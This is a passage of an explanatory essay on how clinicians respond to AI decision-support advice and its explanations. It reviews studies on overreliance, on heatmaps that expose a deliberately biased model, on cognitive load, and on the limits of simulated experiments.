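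Lack of effort can't explain every error. When the warnings were wrong, 46% of students missed the danger even after opening the page that described it, compared with 35% when they had no warnings. Some may have skimmed the page, but the 35% figure suggests that many didn't recognize the problem, as might be expected of students. Lyell and colleagues note that earlier attempts to prompt people to check, or to train them about overreliance, had little success. A cognitive forcing design could make a doctor open the right page, but its success would still depend on how she read it.

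Experienced prescribers might recognize more of the errors, but they also see far more warnings. The prescribers in *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers* described excessive alerts as disruptive and also mentioned the risk of relying on the system too much. Someone who has dismissed many needless warnings that day may treat the next one differently from a student seeing such software for the first time.

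### What an ambulance crew can take in

The students could at least give the screen most of their attention. Hou and colleagues interviewed 25 American emergency clinicians who treat patients before they reach hospital, sometimes in chaotic or dangerous places. The clinicians described tunnel vision during calls and "falling to the level of training", which means doing what they have practised most. A clinician in that state can miss a radio message or fail to notice a patient's vital signs getting worse during a procedure, and would miss a written explanation on a screen just as easily.

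The crews worried about unreliable technology, advice that ignored the circumstances, and extra steps in their work. They also depend on situational awareness, the ability to notice what is happening, understand it and anticipate what comes next. Hou and colleagues cite research showing that people who monitor an automated system notice its failures more slowly than people who do the task themselves. If an AI monitored the patient's heart rhythm, the paramedic might have less idea of what the rhythm should look like when the AI's advice was wrong.

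How much a crew can absorb probably depends on the stage of the call. On the way, the crew gets updates from the dispatcher and forms a first picture of the scene. Treating the patient requires the most coordination, because crew members have to combine what they see with the patient's history, the monitors and the treatment protocol while talking to one another. A short explanation might help on the way but not beside the patient. Interviews can't settle this, especially since stressed crews may remember a call poorly.

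### Heatmaps that gave the error away

The students' warnings always came with details, so the prescribing experiment can't separate the effect of an explanation from that of the advice. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues separated the two in a 2023 experiment published in *JAMA*. Malcom and Smith describe it in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, written for the University of Michigan. In the experiment, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read about real patients with respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each participant saw nine cases, and 226 of the clinicians received explanations with the AI's advice, according to The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors.

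The researchers deliberately biased some of the AI models. One rated pneumonia as highly likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Its explanation was a heatmap of the chest X-ray, which could show that the model was responding to something irrelevant, such as low bone density. Without AI, the clinicians were correct about 73% of the time. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| | Advice only | Advice with heatmap |
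|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | about −9 |

The last figure comes from AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The biased models lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11 points. The heatmaps recovered about two of those points, which may be due to chance.

This result suggests that explanations can fail even when they contain the necessary information. A heatmap over the bones, like the metal clip in the earlier example, is a visible sign that the AI has used the wrong evidence. Jabbour thinks clinicians have to understand what an explanation means. A doctor who doesn't know that a model can infer a patient's age from the bones may dismiss an oddly placed patch as harmless. Others may never have looked closely at the heatmap, and accuracy alone can't show which happened.

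The radiologists studied by Senoner and colleagues also overruled no more bad advice with heatmaps than without them. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes another small experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the influential areas raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. On this evidence, professionals benefit mostly from the advice itself. The main exception is the factory inspectors, who had a picture of a faultless board.

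### More explanation, little change in load

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) asked 28 American clinicians, most of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians first worked alone, then saw the AI's suggestion. Later stages added more explanation, first the AI's probabilities, then the suspected location of the tumour, and finally areas of high and low confidence around it.

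Ratings of mental demand were slightly lower with each layer of explanation than with the suggestion alone, but none of the differences was significant. Stress rose by 0.39 points on a five-point scale when the location first appeared (p = 0.015), but did not rise significantly at the last stage, which contained more information. These results neither support nor refute the overload claim, because everyone went through the stages in the same order and practice could have hidden an increase in load.

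Rezaeian and colleagues found that clinicians trusted the AI less, agreed with it less and took longer to decide when its confidence was below 90%, which is a sensible reaction. They also conclude that high confidence led to overreliance and lowered accuracy, but the figures behind this are doubtful. Compared with advice that had no confidence score, accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower with high-confidence advice and 8.7 points lower with lower-confidence advice. They report the smaller drop as significant (p = 0.020) but the larger one as far from significant (p = 0.675).

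It would be strange for the much smaller difference to be the statistically significant one. If the paper swapped the two p-values, both estimates would have almost the same standard error, as they do in its results for trust. The significant drop would then be for images on which the AI's confidence was low, and those images were probably just harder. The abstract also reports that high confidence substantially increased trust, but that increase could easily be chance (p = 0.169).

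### What a simulated case leaves out

Apart from Jabbour's experiment, the studies of qualified clinicians are small. The pathology and breast cancer experiments had 28 participants each, and *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a randomized experiment with physicians, had between 23 and 30 in each of its four groups. The 2026 imaging review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. Most of this research could miss a moderate effect of explanations on overreliance.

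Short cases on a screen also lack the fatigue and accountability of a shift. A pathologist's time pressure usually comes from the number of samples waiting, and a ten-second limit on one image doesn't reproduce the effect of reading the hundredth image of the day. Poor sleep and trouble with colleagues can add to the strain. In the experiments, mistakes harmed nobody, and clinicians didn't have to justify them later.

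These omissions could bias the results in either direction. Rosbach and colleagues suspect that experts take less care in an online study than at work, which would make the experiments exaggerate overreliance. But fatigue and months of mostly correct advice might make a doctor check less than she would in a single session. A clinician who has to answer for a decision may also follow the AI because disagreeing with it would be harder to defend.

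*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* used a more lifelike design. Physicians examined six simulated intensive-care patients with sepsis, using a mannequin and patient records. An experimenter playing the bedside nurse then asked what to prescribe for the next hour and waited for an answer. The eye tracker could record whether the physician looked at the AI's explanation. However, six simulated patients don't reproduce the workload of a night shift.

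AI aids already in use make mistakes, so researchers can study how doctors respond to wrong advice without deliberately giving it, which would be unethical with real patients. A hospital could randomly show or hide the aid's explanation, record how long doctors spend on it and on the X-ray, and later compare their decisions with the confirmed diagnoses. Comparing the first and last hours of a shift, or quiet and busy nights, would show whether tired or hurried doctors stop reading the explanation and whether they then accept more of the aid's mistakes.
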